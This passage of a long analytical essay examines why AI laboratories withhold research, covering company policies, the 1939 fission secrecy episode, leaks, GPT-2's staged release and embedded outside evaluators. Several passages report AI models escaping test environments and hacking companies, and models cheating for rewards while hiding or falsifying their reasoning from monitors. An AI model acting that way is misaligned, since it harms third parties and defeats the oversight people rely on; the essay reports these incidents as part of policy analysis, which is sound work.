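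*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published that April, sets out five principles for OpenAI, none of which mentions publishing research. Altman promises to resist the concentration of power and to explain changes in the company's principles, and he calls its early nervousness about releasing GPT-2 "a misplaced worry". OpenAI has published less, as its Charter forecast, but by Sutskever's account the first big step had more to do with competition than with the reasons the company gave in 2018.

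### Anthropic

In March 2023 Anthropic explained that it generally doesn't publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". Its examples were making language models more efficient and improving reinforcement learning algorithms, so the policy would have covered both Alder's scoring rule and the Chinchilla result. Anthropic also intended to be careful about demonstrating new capabilities, even without publishing how it had achieved them.

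Anthropic held back the first version of Claude months before ChatGPT appeared, giving up a chance to be first in what became an enormous market. That makes the decision better evidence of the company's motives than the statement. Concern for profit alone would hardly explain it, although a company about a year old may also have doubted that it could run a popular product. Anthropic began deploying Claude once the gap between the model and the best publicly available systems had narrowed.

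Critics object that Anthropic's products have advanced the frontier anyway. Even when a company keeps its methods secret, rivals can see from its models what is possible and try to beat them, and the revenue pays for the next model. Anthropic's strategy made this hard to avoid, because the company held that many safety problems appear only in the largest models and that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. That is a serious argument for building frontier models, but it commits Anthropic to keeping up with its competitors while hoping to slow the pace of development. Limiting access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners did much more to prevent misuse than acceleration, since rivals still learned what such a model could do.

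The 2023 statement describes a general practice that allows exceptions, and it is poor evidence of Anthropic's reasons in 2026. The company still keeps the weights of its Claude models private, and it briefly had a policy, described earlier, that let it secretly worsen answers for users who seemed to be training a competing system. This behaviour fits the older practice, but a company that had dropped the safety reason and kept the commercial one would behave in the same way. In 2022 Anthropic had no product on sale, so secrecy protected little revenue and meant giving up some scientific recognition. Now that it has a large business to protect, outsiders can infer much less about its concern for safety from its silence about methods.

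### Google DeepMind

Hassabis's 2016 email shows that he had doubts about openness long before ChatGPT threatened Google's business. But he also had a competitive reason to want OpenAI to be less open, since that would have made it a less attractive employer. Three weeks before the email, Altman had told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI. By early 2023, the year after DeepMind published the Chinchilla paper, Hassabis was suggesting that the whole industry might have to share less.

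In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. The report drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) summarised the report as saying that researchers now needed several approvals to publish and that some papers had to wait six months. The embargo applied to strategically sensitive work on generative AI. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field.

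Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind held back work showing that Google's own models performed worse than others. That work would have taught competitors nothing about building better models, so fear of accelerating AI capabilities can't explain why it was withheld, though fear of bad publicity can.

DeepMind also reportedly held back research on weaknesses in the models of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. This decision is harder to interpret, because DeepMind competes with OpenAI and would seem to gain from publishing the research. DeepMind might have feared that OpenAI would retaliate with a paper on Gemini, Google's family of models. It might also have worried that attackers would exploit the weaknesses before OpenAI fixed them, which would be a good safety reason to delay publication, but not to withhold the research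 permanently.

The length of the embargo suggests a commercial motive. Many open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about six months, so a result published after that delay has lost much of its competitive value. Because the danger of a result doesn't fade on a fixed schedule, a laboratory worried about acceleration would more naturally make publication depend on whether rivals already had the method or whether safety research had caught up with it.

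### How little AI start-ups publish

These three laboratories are unusual in having published so much. In a preprint posted in July 2026, the Stanford metascientist John Ioannidis and colleagues examined all 317 AI "unicorns" (private companies valued at more than \$1 billion) that existed between 1998 and 2025. In 2015 Ioannidis had been the first to question publicly why Theranos, a blood-testing start-up that turned out to be fraudulent, had no peer-reviewed research, and he wondered whether AI companies showed a similar pattern.

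The team searched for journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints from each company, counting only those in which a company researcher had played a leading role. Celina Zhao of *Science*, quoted in Roughly Daily's *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations*, reports that this meant being the first or last author. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) says it meant being the first or corresponding author. The search found 1,389 peer-reviewed publications and 688 preprints, a total of 2,077.

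More than half of the 317 companies had no qualifying publication, so the others averaged at least 13 each. That average is misleading, because the top 5% of companies, about 16, received over 90% of the citations. OpenAI alone received nearly 40%, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more qualifying papers. Together, the companies produced about one in every thousand AI papers published in 2025.

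Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, pointed out that many companies now announce their work in blog posts and technical reports, which the study didn't track. He cared less about where companies publish than about whether they release enough code, data or weights for others to check the work and build on it. This is a strong objection to treating the figures as a measure of secrecy. A count of papers can also make a company look more open than it is. OpenAI's GPT-4 report ran to 98 pages without describing how the company trained the model.

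A company that publishes no papers may have nothing to withhold. Many of the 317 presumably sell products that run on someone else's model and do little capabilities research. The study shows that most successful AI companies don't contribute to the scientific literature, but it can't show how many chose to keep a result private.

The experts Zhao interviewed mostly attributed the pattern to money. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas contrasted AI with the drug industry, where a company can publish a discovery because a patent protects it. AI companies have learned that disclosing a technical advance often earns them little. Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, said that "the company's job is to advance money" and doubted that anyone was paying Google for the transformer, parts of which Google had patented.

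The study also found that companies in China consistently published more than those in the United States. Any danger from publishing capabilities research exists in both countries, so danger alone can't account for the difference. Commercial position could, because a company that is catching up gains users and a reputation by being open, and it has fewer secrets that the leaders would want. Chinese executives may also worry less about acceleration than American ones do.

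### What secrecy costs in recruitment

Sutskever had expected openness to help OpenAI hire. If he was right, a laboratory that becomes more secretive should find hiring harder, and Google DeepMind's recent difficulties seem at first to confirm this. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. DeepMind hired about 12 such people for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. In 2022–23 it accounted for 49% of such hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was only 18.6%.

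Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said that the decline coincided with DeepMind's stricter publication rules, and the company's researchers thought the rules might have weakened one of its main attractions. This is only a loose correlation, because the 2023 figure comes from nearly two years before the Financial Times reported the new rules. Linking the two would require knowing whether the decline became steeper after the rules changed.

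Scientists may have left DeepMind for many reasons other than having papers refused. Current and former employees told Nolan about large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) describes models that had fallen behind the American frontier, and quotes a source who said that Google usually responded to poor performance with a huge reorganisation. The AlphaFold 2 paper had 29 authors, 13 of whom have left DeepMind. The company had reassigned most of the 29 to other work in the year before July 2026, which could drive away even a scientist who had never had a paper refused.

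The strongest evidence against blaming publication rules for the departures from DeepMind is that, over the previous year, a quarter of those leaving joined Anthropic, the laboratory with an explicit policy of not publishing capabilities research. Researchers who cared most about publishing their methods would have been unlikely to choose it. Another 14% joined OpenAI. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for every one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta.

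Breaking a promise may hurt a laboratory more than never having made one. A former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 "thought they were joining an AI research lab" and then ended up building products for Google. People who join Anthropic know its policy in advance and may agree with it.

Employment records could separate these causes better than the published totals do. Suppose that after the rules changed, the yearly departure rate rose from 4% to 12% among scientists who often publish and from 4% to 9% among engineers who rarely do. The engineers' increase of five percentage points would reflect pay, morale and other causes common to both groups. The scientists' additional three points would roughly estimate the effect of the rules, provided rivals hadn't also started to bid harder for scientists than for engineers.

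Anthropic's success supports one premise of the argument for withholding, that a laboratory can keep results private and still employ good people. Anthropic has done so with the help of high pay and a mission that many of its staff believe in.

### Telling the motives apart

Since both motives lead a laboratory to hide its training methods, the useful evidence comes from decisions on which they would disagree.

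| Decision | A laboratory that fears acceleration | A laboratory that fears competitors |
|---|---|---|
| When to publish safety results | Promptly, unless they reveal a useful method | Late, if they help rivals or worry customers |
| What to do with unflattering results | Publish them | Bury them |
| How to use a method it withholds | Slowly, or with extra precautions | At once, in the next product |
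| When to end the secrecy | When safety research catches up or others have the method | When the commercial advantage has gone |

OpenAI published one unflattering result when it revealed that graders had seen its models' reasoning during training. Anthropic has published interpretability research even though some of it helped inspire a more efficient competitor to the transformer. DeepMind has the worst record of publishing unflattering results, if its scientists' account is accurate.

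A purely commercial laboratory might also publish safety research, because doing so attracts staff and reassures customers. Withholding an embarrassing evaluation reveals more about a laboratory's motives, because concern for safety gives no reason to do it. The reason for a delay is harder to identify when a safety result contains a useful technique, as much of the work on human feedback does. The clearest evidence therefore comes from how laboratories handle evaluations and reports of failures, which help rivals least.

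The most demanding test of whether safety is the reason seems to be how a laboratory uses what it withholds. A better training method speeds up its owner as well as anyone who copies it, so a developer worried only about how soon advanced AI arrives should hesitate to use it at all. By that standard, the first Claude counts in Anthropic's favour, and rapid releases since then count against every large laboratory. But a developer worried mainly about close races could consistently use the method to pull ahead, then use the lead for safety work. The test is then whether it ever does so, for instance by testing a finished model for several extra months while competitors catch up.

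A small calculation shows how much these observations can tell an outsider. Let $S$ be the hypothesis that safety explains Alder's secrecy, $C$ the hypothesis that commerce does, and $E$ something the outsider observes. Then

$$\frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(C \mid E)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(C)} \times \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid C)}$$

Suppose the outsider starts by thinking the two motives equally likely. Alder publishes a report that omits its training method. Laboratories with either motive would do this 95% of the time, so the odds don't change. The outsider then learns that Alder withheld a test in which Birch's model did better. If a safety-minded laboratory would do this 10% of the time and a commercial one 40%, the odds of a safety motive fall to one to four, a probability of 20%. Finally, the outsider learns that Alder delayed releasing a finished model for six months to study it. If 20% of safety-minded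 laboratories would do this but only 2% of commercial ones, the odds rise tenfold, and the probability becomes 71%.

The percentages are invented, and real laboratories have mixed motives. Hundreds of people work on these decisions, and a researcher may withhold a method for fear of the harm it could do, while the manager who approves the decision is thinking about market share. Motives also change as models improve. Sutskever's forecast that safety would eventually become the obvious reason for secrecy is more plausible now than when he made it, at least for access to the models.

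### Whether the motive matters

Some people who want less capabilities research in public don't much care why a laboratory keeps quiet. Soares, for example, praised DeepMind for its suspected secrecy without first asking whether its motives were good. If Alder withholds its scoring rule, Birch has to do without it for just as long whether Alder is protecting its profits or acting from conscience. A company that profits from keeping a method private will also guard it without needing persuasion, a regulator or an agreement.

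A laboratory's motive does not change the effect of withholding a single training method, but it matters more for a whole policy because it affects which other results the laboratory withholds. Suppose two laboratories, Alder and Birch, keep the same 20 training methods private, Alder for safety and Birch for profit. Birch also withholds five studies of its own models' failures. Publishing those studies would not have sped up anyone's capabilities work, and it might have warned other developers about problems in their own systems. Rivals lose the same 20 methods under both policies, but safety researchers lose much more under Birch's.

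Secrecy for profit also lasts only while it earns more than publishing would. If keeping a method private is worth \$50 million to Birch this year and publishing it would bring in \$80 million through new customers and easier hiring, Birch will publish, however much the method speeds up the race. The same calculation could lead it to advertise a startling capability that a more cautious company would keep quiet. Whatever its motive, a laboratory that withholds a method but uses it at full speed is still advancing AI. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made this point about the Ioannidis study, saying that AI research risks accelerating dangerous models whether companies publish it or keep it secret.

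Motive matters most when a company cites safety to justify keeping information from people who could check its conduct. Jess Whittlestone, then head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good reasons for saying so little about GPT-4. She still preferred written standards, with independent third parties scrutinising the risks, to letting individual companies make such decisions alone. An independent reviewer who can read the withheld paper can judge whether publishing it would be dangerous, without having to guess at the company's motive.

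## Keeping research private inside a laboratory

A laboratory that withholds a method, for whatever reason, must keep it secret for long enough to matter without losing the staff it needs. The third premise of the argument for withholding is that laboratories can do this. Two small organisations have made secrecy their official policy and published their rules. In 1939, a group of physicists tried something harder and at first failed.

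### MIRI's closed research

MIRI now campaigns for a treaty, but in 2018 it mainly did theoretical research on how people could direct a very capable AI system. That year, Nate Soares announced in MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* that most of its research would become "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety.

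Part of his reasoning was that privacy would help the researchers think. They knew that an insight about controlling AI might help someone build stronger AI years later, so they shied away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet checked. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep all ideas private. Under the new policy, researchers could share an idea with colleagues and worry about its dangers only before telling the public.

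Soares used two examples from mathematics to explain why it was hard to tell in advance which ideas were safe to publish. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower bound for every result, which guarantees a limit on the error but doesn't make any computation faster. If MIRI's theories turned out like that, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. A theory like that might also advance capabilities, and it could take many years to find out.

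He also thought that outsiders would lose little, because the ideas were still half-formed and few people wanted them. He expected the policy's other drawbacks to be substantial. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, get comments from outside scientists, and show donors what they were paying for. These drawbacks were why MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier.

MIRI could still recruit researchers at first. Its *2018 in review* (2019) lists three new research staff since the previous year's fundraiser and predicts six to eight hires by the end of 2019. But at the end of 2020 Soares wrote that the research had largely failed and would no longer be MIRI's main effort. Because MIRI had kept the technical details private, few outsiders could learn from the failure or suggest a way around it. In 2024 MIRI turned to policy and public outreach, so secrecy no longer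 served much purpose.

No known leak played a part in this, but MIRI's research was easy to keep secret. MIRI had few staff and no product, and Soares guessed that most outsiders would see no practical use for the work. A company can't expect its rivals to ignore a training method that is worth \$100 million to them.

### Conjecture's rules for secrets

Conjecture's position was closer to a large laboratory's, because it experimented with large models and expected to come across ways of improving them. Its founders had also found sensitive ideas hard to control at EleutherAI, a public online community. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, published in 2022, covers "infohazards", meaning information that would bring AGI closer if it spread. Every project was assigned one of three levels of disclosure.

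| Level | Who may know | Who must agree to relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals on a written list | Everyone on the project, and the company's infohazard coordinator |
| Private | Chosen groups, such as Conjecture and one other safety organisation | Everyone on the project, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | |

Connor Leahy was the coordinator and knew every secret. Any employee could ask to start a project as a secret, and Leahy needed a good reason to refuse. Staff were to share secrets aloud where possible instead of writing them down. Anyone who deliberately leaked a secret, including the company's leaders, would lose their job.

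The written lists came from a simple calculation. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is

$$0.95^{30} \approx 21\%$$

At 99% each it is 74%, and at 90% only 4%. With a list of five people at 95% each, it is 77%.

Conjecture also wanted to keep quiet about some things that were already public. Employees weren't supposed to reveal that the company was using, or even interested in, a published technique for training networks faster, because this would draw attention to the technique. Such a rule follows naturally from Leahy's view that the main danger of GPT-3 was people knowing it was possible.

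Rules like these hinder a research company's work. Conjecture observed that asking many people about one's work helps a lot, and that 99% of ideas are useful only as "brain food" for others. Someone on a secret project could tell colleagues only that the project existed. Giving every member a veto over publication would also keep some harmless work private. The rules were meant to prevent accidents, not to stop spies. Conjecture planned to review them every quarter, but little public evidence shows what the reviews found, how long the rules lasted or how much they hindered research.

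### Nuclear fission in 1939 and 1940

A neutron can split a uranium nucleus in two. The split releases new neutrons, and if these cause more than one further split on average, the chain reaction grows and could release enough energy to power or destroy a city. In early 1939 nobody knew how many neutrons each split released.

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He predicted that it would seem "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Szilard tried again in New York, where Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered his first appeal with "Nuts!" The historian Spencer Weart reconstructed the New York episode from letters and interviews in *Scientists with a secret*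 (1976).

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, warning of bombs and saying that he might later send a cable proposing secrecy. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later about his own fission experiments and didn't mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March Joliot's team published its discovery that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia group had found the same thing and sent its papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then persuaded Fermi to ask the journal to delay publication. The crucial number of neutrons per fission was still unpublished, so Szilard's friends cabled Paris, proposing that physicists keep sending papers to journals, which would record the dates to establish who was first but hold off printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain,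 France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

The plan nearly worked. Two leading British physicists supported it, Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts, and a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate. Joliot replied that the proposal was very reasonable but too late, because an American news agency had already reported the Washington group's work. The agency had wrongly described that work, which concerned a harmless side effect, as the same discovery as his. When Szilard's side explained the mistake, Joliot cabled that his opinion was "to publish now".

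Joliot's team published partly because he believed in open science. He and his colleagues expected others to publish first if they waited, which could cost them funding for nuclear power, and they thought a bomb was many years away. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact whose only visible backers were two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Even if everyone kept to it, copies of the manuscripts would probably reach Germany.

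On 22 April Joliot's team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Within weeks scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and official research programmes followed.

Szilard had more success the following year. He withheld his own calculations for a nuclear reactor and persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis. Fermi had measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and the measurement showed that graphite, a form of carbon, would work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure private, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, eventually took Szilard's side.

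German physicists then made their own measurement and got a figure more than twice as high, probably because their graphite contained impurities such as boron. They gave up on carbon and relied on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Two members of Joliot's team, who had by then escaped to Cambridge, made a similar mistake. But they were in contact with the Allied project, so somebody could eventually check their figure against Fermi's.

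In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards making plutonium, apparently without seeing its connection to fission. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin used his seat on a scientific committee to ask journal editors to send him any paper on fission before printing it. Within a few weeks American physicists were censoring all research on fission without government involvement.

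It is uncertain how much difference this made. MIRI's *New report* (2015) on Szilard concludes that his efforts probably slowed the German project somewhat, but that the project fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons. Weart thinks that publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through foreign journals in a library and noticed that the Americans who had been writing about fission had stopped. From their silence alone, he guessed that they were working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin to say so. His letter was not the only warning, since Soviet spies had already reported on the British project.

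### What the fission case shows about AI

Szilard's 1939 plan needed everyone's consent, and Joliot's refusal alone was enough to end it. An agreement among AI laboratories to withhold a result would have the same weakness. Joliot seems to have refused out of distrust rather than indifference to danger. Weart suggests that Joliot might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to him, so it would probably matter a good deal who proposed such an agreement today.

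AI laboratories could easily copy some of the physicists' remedies. Breit told the journal editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit. Szilard wanted extra pay for young physicists whose careers still depended on publishing. AI laboratories already pay well, but they could also, at almost no expense, keep dated records of unpublished work that researchers could reveal later.

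Breit also had an advantage that nobody in AI has, because nearly all important American physics papers passed through the office of one journal editor, whereas an AI researcher can post a preprint in an afternoon. But only a few companies can produce results that need a frontier laboratory's computers, and those companies could in principle control whether the results are published.

The carbon measurement resembles the Chinchilla result because in both cases rivals were using a wrong number while the right one was secret. But German physicists couldn't buy Fermi's reactor or hire his assistants, whereas AI companies can buy access to a rival's models and hire its researchers.

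Unlike people who want to slow AI down, the physicists were hiding results from an enemy while the Allies built a bomb as fast as they could. The bomb was ready in 1945. Secrecy may have helped decide who got it first, but it gave the world no extra time to prepare. The case is therefore much better evidence that withholding research can widen a lead than that it can delay a technology.

Flyorov's discovery also shows that a laboratory points its rivals towards a subject when it suddenly stops publishing on it. This is an argument for a general policy of secrecy about training methods over case-by-case decisions, because a laboratory that has always been quiet about its methods reveals less.

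### How private results get out

Leaks shorten the delay that secrecy would otherwise bring. In an earlier example, a method that Alder withheld became public after eight months on average, because other laboratories found and published it. Suppose 50 people at Alder know the method, and once a year, on average, one of them moves to Birch and uses it there. If both routes work at a constant rate, Birch's average wait is

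$$\frac{1}{\frac{1}{8} + \frac{1}{12}} = 4.8 \text{ months}$$

If only ten people know the method, and each is as likely to leave as before, the wait is 7.1 months. Keeping the group this small restores most of the lost delay, but ten people may not be enough to build a new method into a large company's training system.

Employees often move between the leading laboratories. For example, a quarter of the people who recently left Google DeepMind went to Anthropic. They can take a method as short as Chinchilla's with them without copying any files, because it is easy to remember. Some are also accused of taking confidential files. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied such files about its Grok models as he prepared to join OpenAI.

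In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing confidential files about Google's AI computing systems while he was secretly involved with companies in China. The files covered hardware and the software that runs it, which suggests that a thief may want the parts of a result that are hardest to reconstruct.

*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, and that Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during tests. None of these attacks was an attempt to steal a training method for a rival, but they suggest that somebody with a capable model and a motive could try.

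Products can also reveal research results. Companies can train their models on the answers of a rival's model, as Anthropic says three Chinese developers did with Claude. A laboratory can prevent this by not releasing a model, but it still gives rivals information if it demonstrates what the model can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. This showed rivals that such a model was possible, without revealing how Anthropic had trained it.

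Together, these routes make permanent secrecy unlikely for any method that many people use. Such a method could still stay private for several months, and some secrets may last longer if few people need to know them.

### Progress that outsiders can't see

A method kept private still makes the laboratory's own models stronger. The main objection to private research is that frontier capabilities still advance, while the public, governments and outside scientists know less about them.

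Anthropic's recent progress illustrates this well. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises their central estimate: capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. More than half of the speed-up probably came from AI systems doing AI research. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

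Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could have argued that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos Preview. The acceleration became clear only when the internal models were included. An outsider planning for the old pace would have had half as much time as expected, with no warning from published papers.

Some people inside the companies now doubt that their employers can ever safely release their best models. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They described models that had learned to cheat for rewards, and that hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them or wrote misleading versions of it. One proposal was to use frontier models only internally, and some people wanted to stop training new ones altogether. The sources were anonymous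 and the report was not a survey, so it can't show how many employees share these fears.

Using a dangerous model only internally prevents customers from misusing it and makes it harder for rivals to copy. But Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility covers training and its own use of its models. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed training one recent model to improve its security.

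The incidents support the spokesperson's point. OpenAI deliberately left its safeguards off in the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they hacked the three companies. Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, told reporters that internal models haven't necessarily gone through much safety testing, and that the tests companies publish before a release may not reflect how they have used the model. An internal model may also have access to the company's code and computers, unlike a customer's copy.

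Keeping a method private denies it to rivals who might have used it carelessly. It can also increase the risk that the laboratory itself uses the method carelessly, because the laboratory is then the only judge of its own care.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

The proposed remedy is to embed a few outside evaluators in a company, where they can see its unreleased models and internal documents, and have them publish their conclusions about the risks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. It explained that Anthropic couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as information about computing power and training, was commercially sensitive.

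METR can examine a training method without Birch learning it, which is close to ideal for a supporter of withholding. But someone has to decide which of METR's findings Birch may read.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had nevertheless sought considerable control in private talks. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. The negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two laboratories at once.

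The second rule would reduce leaks, but it would also stop any one team from comparing the companies. A person who had dealt with the laboratories told Reuters about a deeper problem: the facts an evaluator needs to explain a risk can also be a company's most valuable secrets. Suppose Alder's models have started to hide their reasoning because of the way Alder rewards them. A useful warning would describe those rewards, which is the same information a useful leak would contain.

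According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decided for themselves what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports, but that it would usually remove secret details and evaluators could say when the cuts were large. Reuters had also seen a contract under which laboratories already let review firms publish confidential details without the company's consent, so laboratories can evidently give evaluators more freedom.

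METR's assessment of Anthropic came out three weeks later and shows how such an arrangement works. Anthropic let METR share its broadest conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is also the argument for withholding capabilities research. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

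Readers can tell from this how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check METR's reasoning, which matters because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions, especially in the analysis of what might slow the acceleration down, but accepted them in exchange for having the report. He suggested that Congress obtain the full version.

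The arrangement produced a public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders with access only to public models could hardly have made that judgement.

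Companies still choose which evaluators get access. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, describes wider doubts about whether the science of evaluation is good enough and whether the evaluators are independent. Even an evaluator with excellent access and full freedom to publish could only tell others that the laboratory should be slowed down, and would have no power to slow it down itself.

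### Soares's two recommendations

Soares advised people tempted by capabilities research to do it only where it would stay private, and preferably not to do it at all. Keeping research private and not doing it have quite different effects. Suppose Alder leads Birch by four months, and a new method would move any laboratory that uses it forward by six. Ignoring leaks and rediscovery, the results are as follows.

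| Who finds the method | What they do | How far the frontier moves | Who leads afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Publishes it | 6 months | Alder, by 4 months |
| Alder | Uses it privately | 6 months | Alder, by 10 months |
| Birch | Publishes it | 6 months | Alder, by 4 months |
| Birch | Uses it privately | 2 months | Birch, by 2 months |
| Nobody | | 0 months | Alder, by 4 months |

If the leading laboratory makes a discovery and keeps it private, its lead widens, but the most advanced system isn't delayed. In that case, secrecy doesn't help someone who mainly fears that AI will arrive too soon. If a laboratory that is behind makes the discovery, secrecy does slow progress at the frontier, though it may also change who is ahead. Only leaving the research undone keeps the frontier where it was in both cases.

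One person's refusal achieves much less than the last row suggests. If a researcher who would have found the method in five months refuses, and the person Alder hires instead finds it in seven, the refusal delays the method by two months. It also removes someone who might have argued inside Alder for keeping the method private. Soares's preferred option would have its full effect only if nearly everyone able to do the research refused, and Szilard couldn't get that much agreement from a few dozen physicists about delaying their papers.

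## Staged and selective disclosure

Wasil and colleagues point out that a laboratory that has found a better training method can still decide which parts to release, when, and whether to tell the public, screened applicants, safety researchers or a few named people. The best-known experiment with limited disclosure is OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019.

### GPT-2

OpenAI described GPT-2 in a paper on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model in four sizes but at first released only the smallest, because it feared that people would use the largest to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam. It also withheld the training code and text. It hoped that releasing one size at a time would let it see what people did with each model before deciding about the next.

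| 2019 | Largest public model | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Published the paper |
| May | 355 million | Gave larger models to selected researchers, and released samples of GPT-2's writing to help people build detectors |
| August | 774 million | Published a report on its findings and a template contract for sharing models privately |
| November | 1.5 billion | Released a detector |

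OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text out of GPT-2, how much human work misuse would still require, and how soon another group would publish something similar. Its staff also monitored public online forums. They found people discussing how to misuse the model but no evidence that anyone had done so, and by May there was less of this discussion.

The selected researchers studied risks that forums wouldn't reveal. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of text from three sizes of GPT-2. The average was 6.07 out of 10 for the model with 355 million parameters, 6.72 for the one with 774 million and 6.91 for the largest. Because the last increase was so small, OpenAI became more willing to release the largest model.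 In a staged release, evidence from one stage should inform the next, as it did here.

Meanwhile, other people were building their own copies. Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich and later a founder of EleutherAI and Conjecture, announced in June that he would release one. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others, and his model turned out to be much weaker than the original. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had just finished master's degrees at Brown University, released a copy with 1.5 billion parameters, built with about \$50,000 worth of cloud computing. For almost eleven weeks, OpenAI withheld its model while anyone could download a similar one.

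When OpenAI released the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Altman has since called the initial worry misplaced, and he seems to be right about GPT-2 itself, since neither the original nor the copy led to any known disaster. That doesn't make staging a bad idea, because OpenAI had presented the release partly as a test case for more powerful models, and the precaution delayed access to one model by less than nine months.

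GPT-2 is a poor precedent for withholding capabilities research. OpenAI was trying to prevent misuse, so it released the model in stages but published the method on the first day. The paper even explained how to collect similar training text by following links that Reddit users had shared and others had upvoted. A rival laboratory needed little else to build a similar model. Headlines about a model too dangerous to release also made it widely known that the method worked.

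### Why a delay works in computer security

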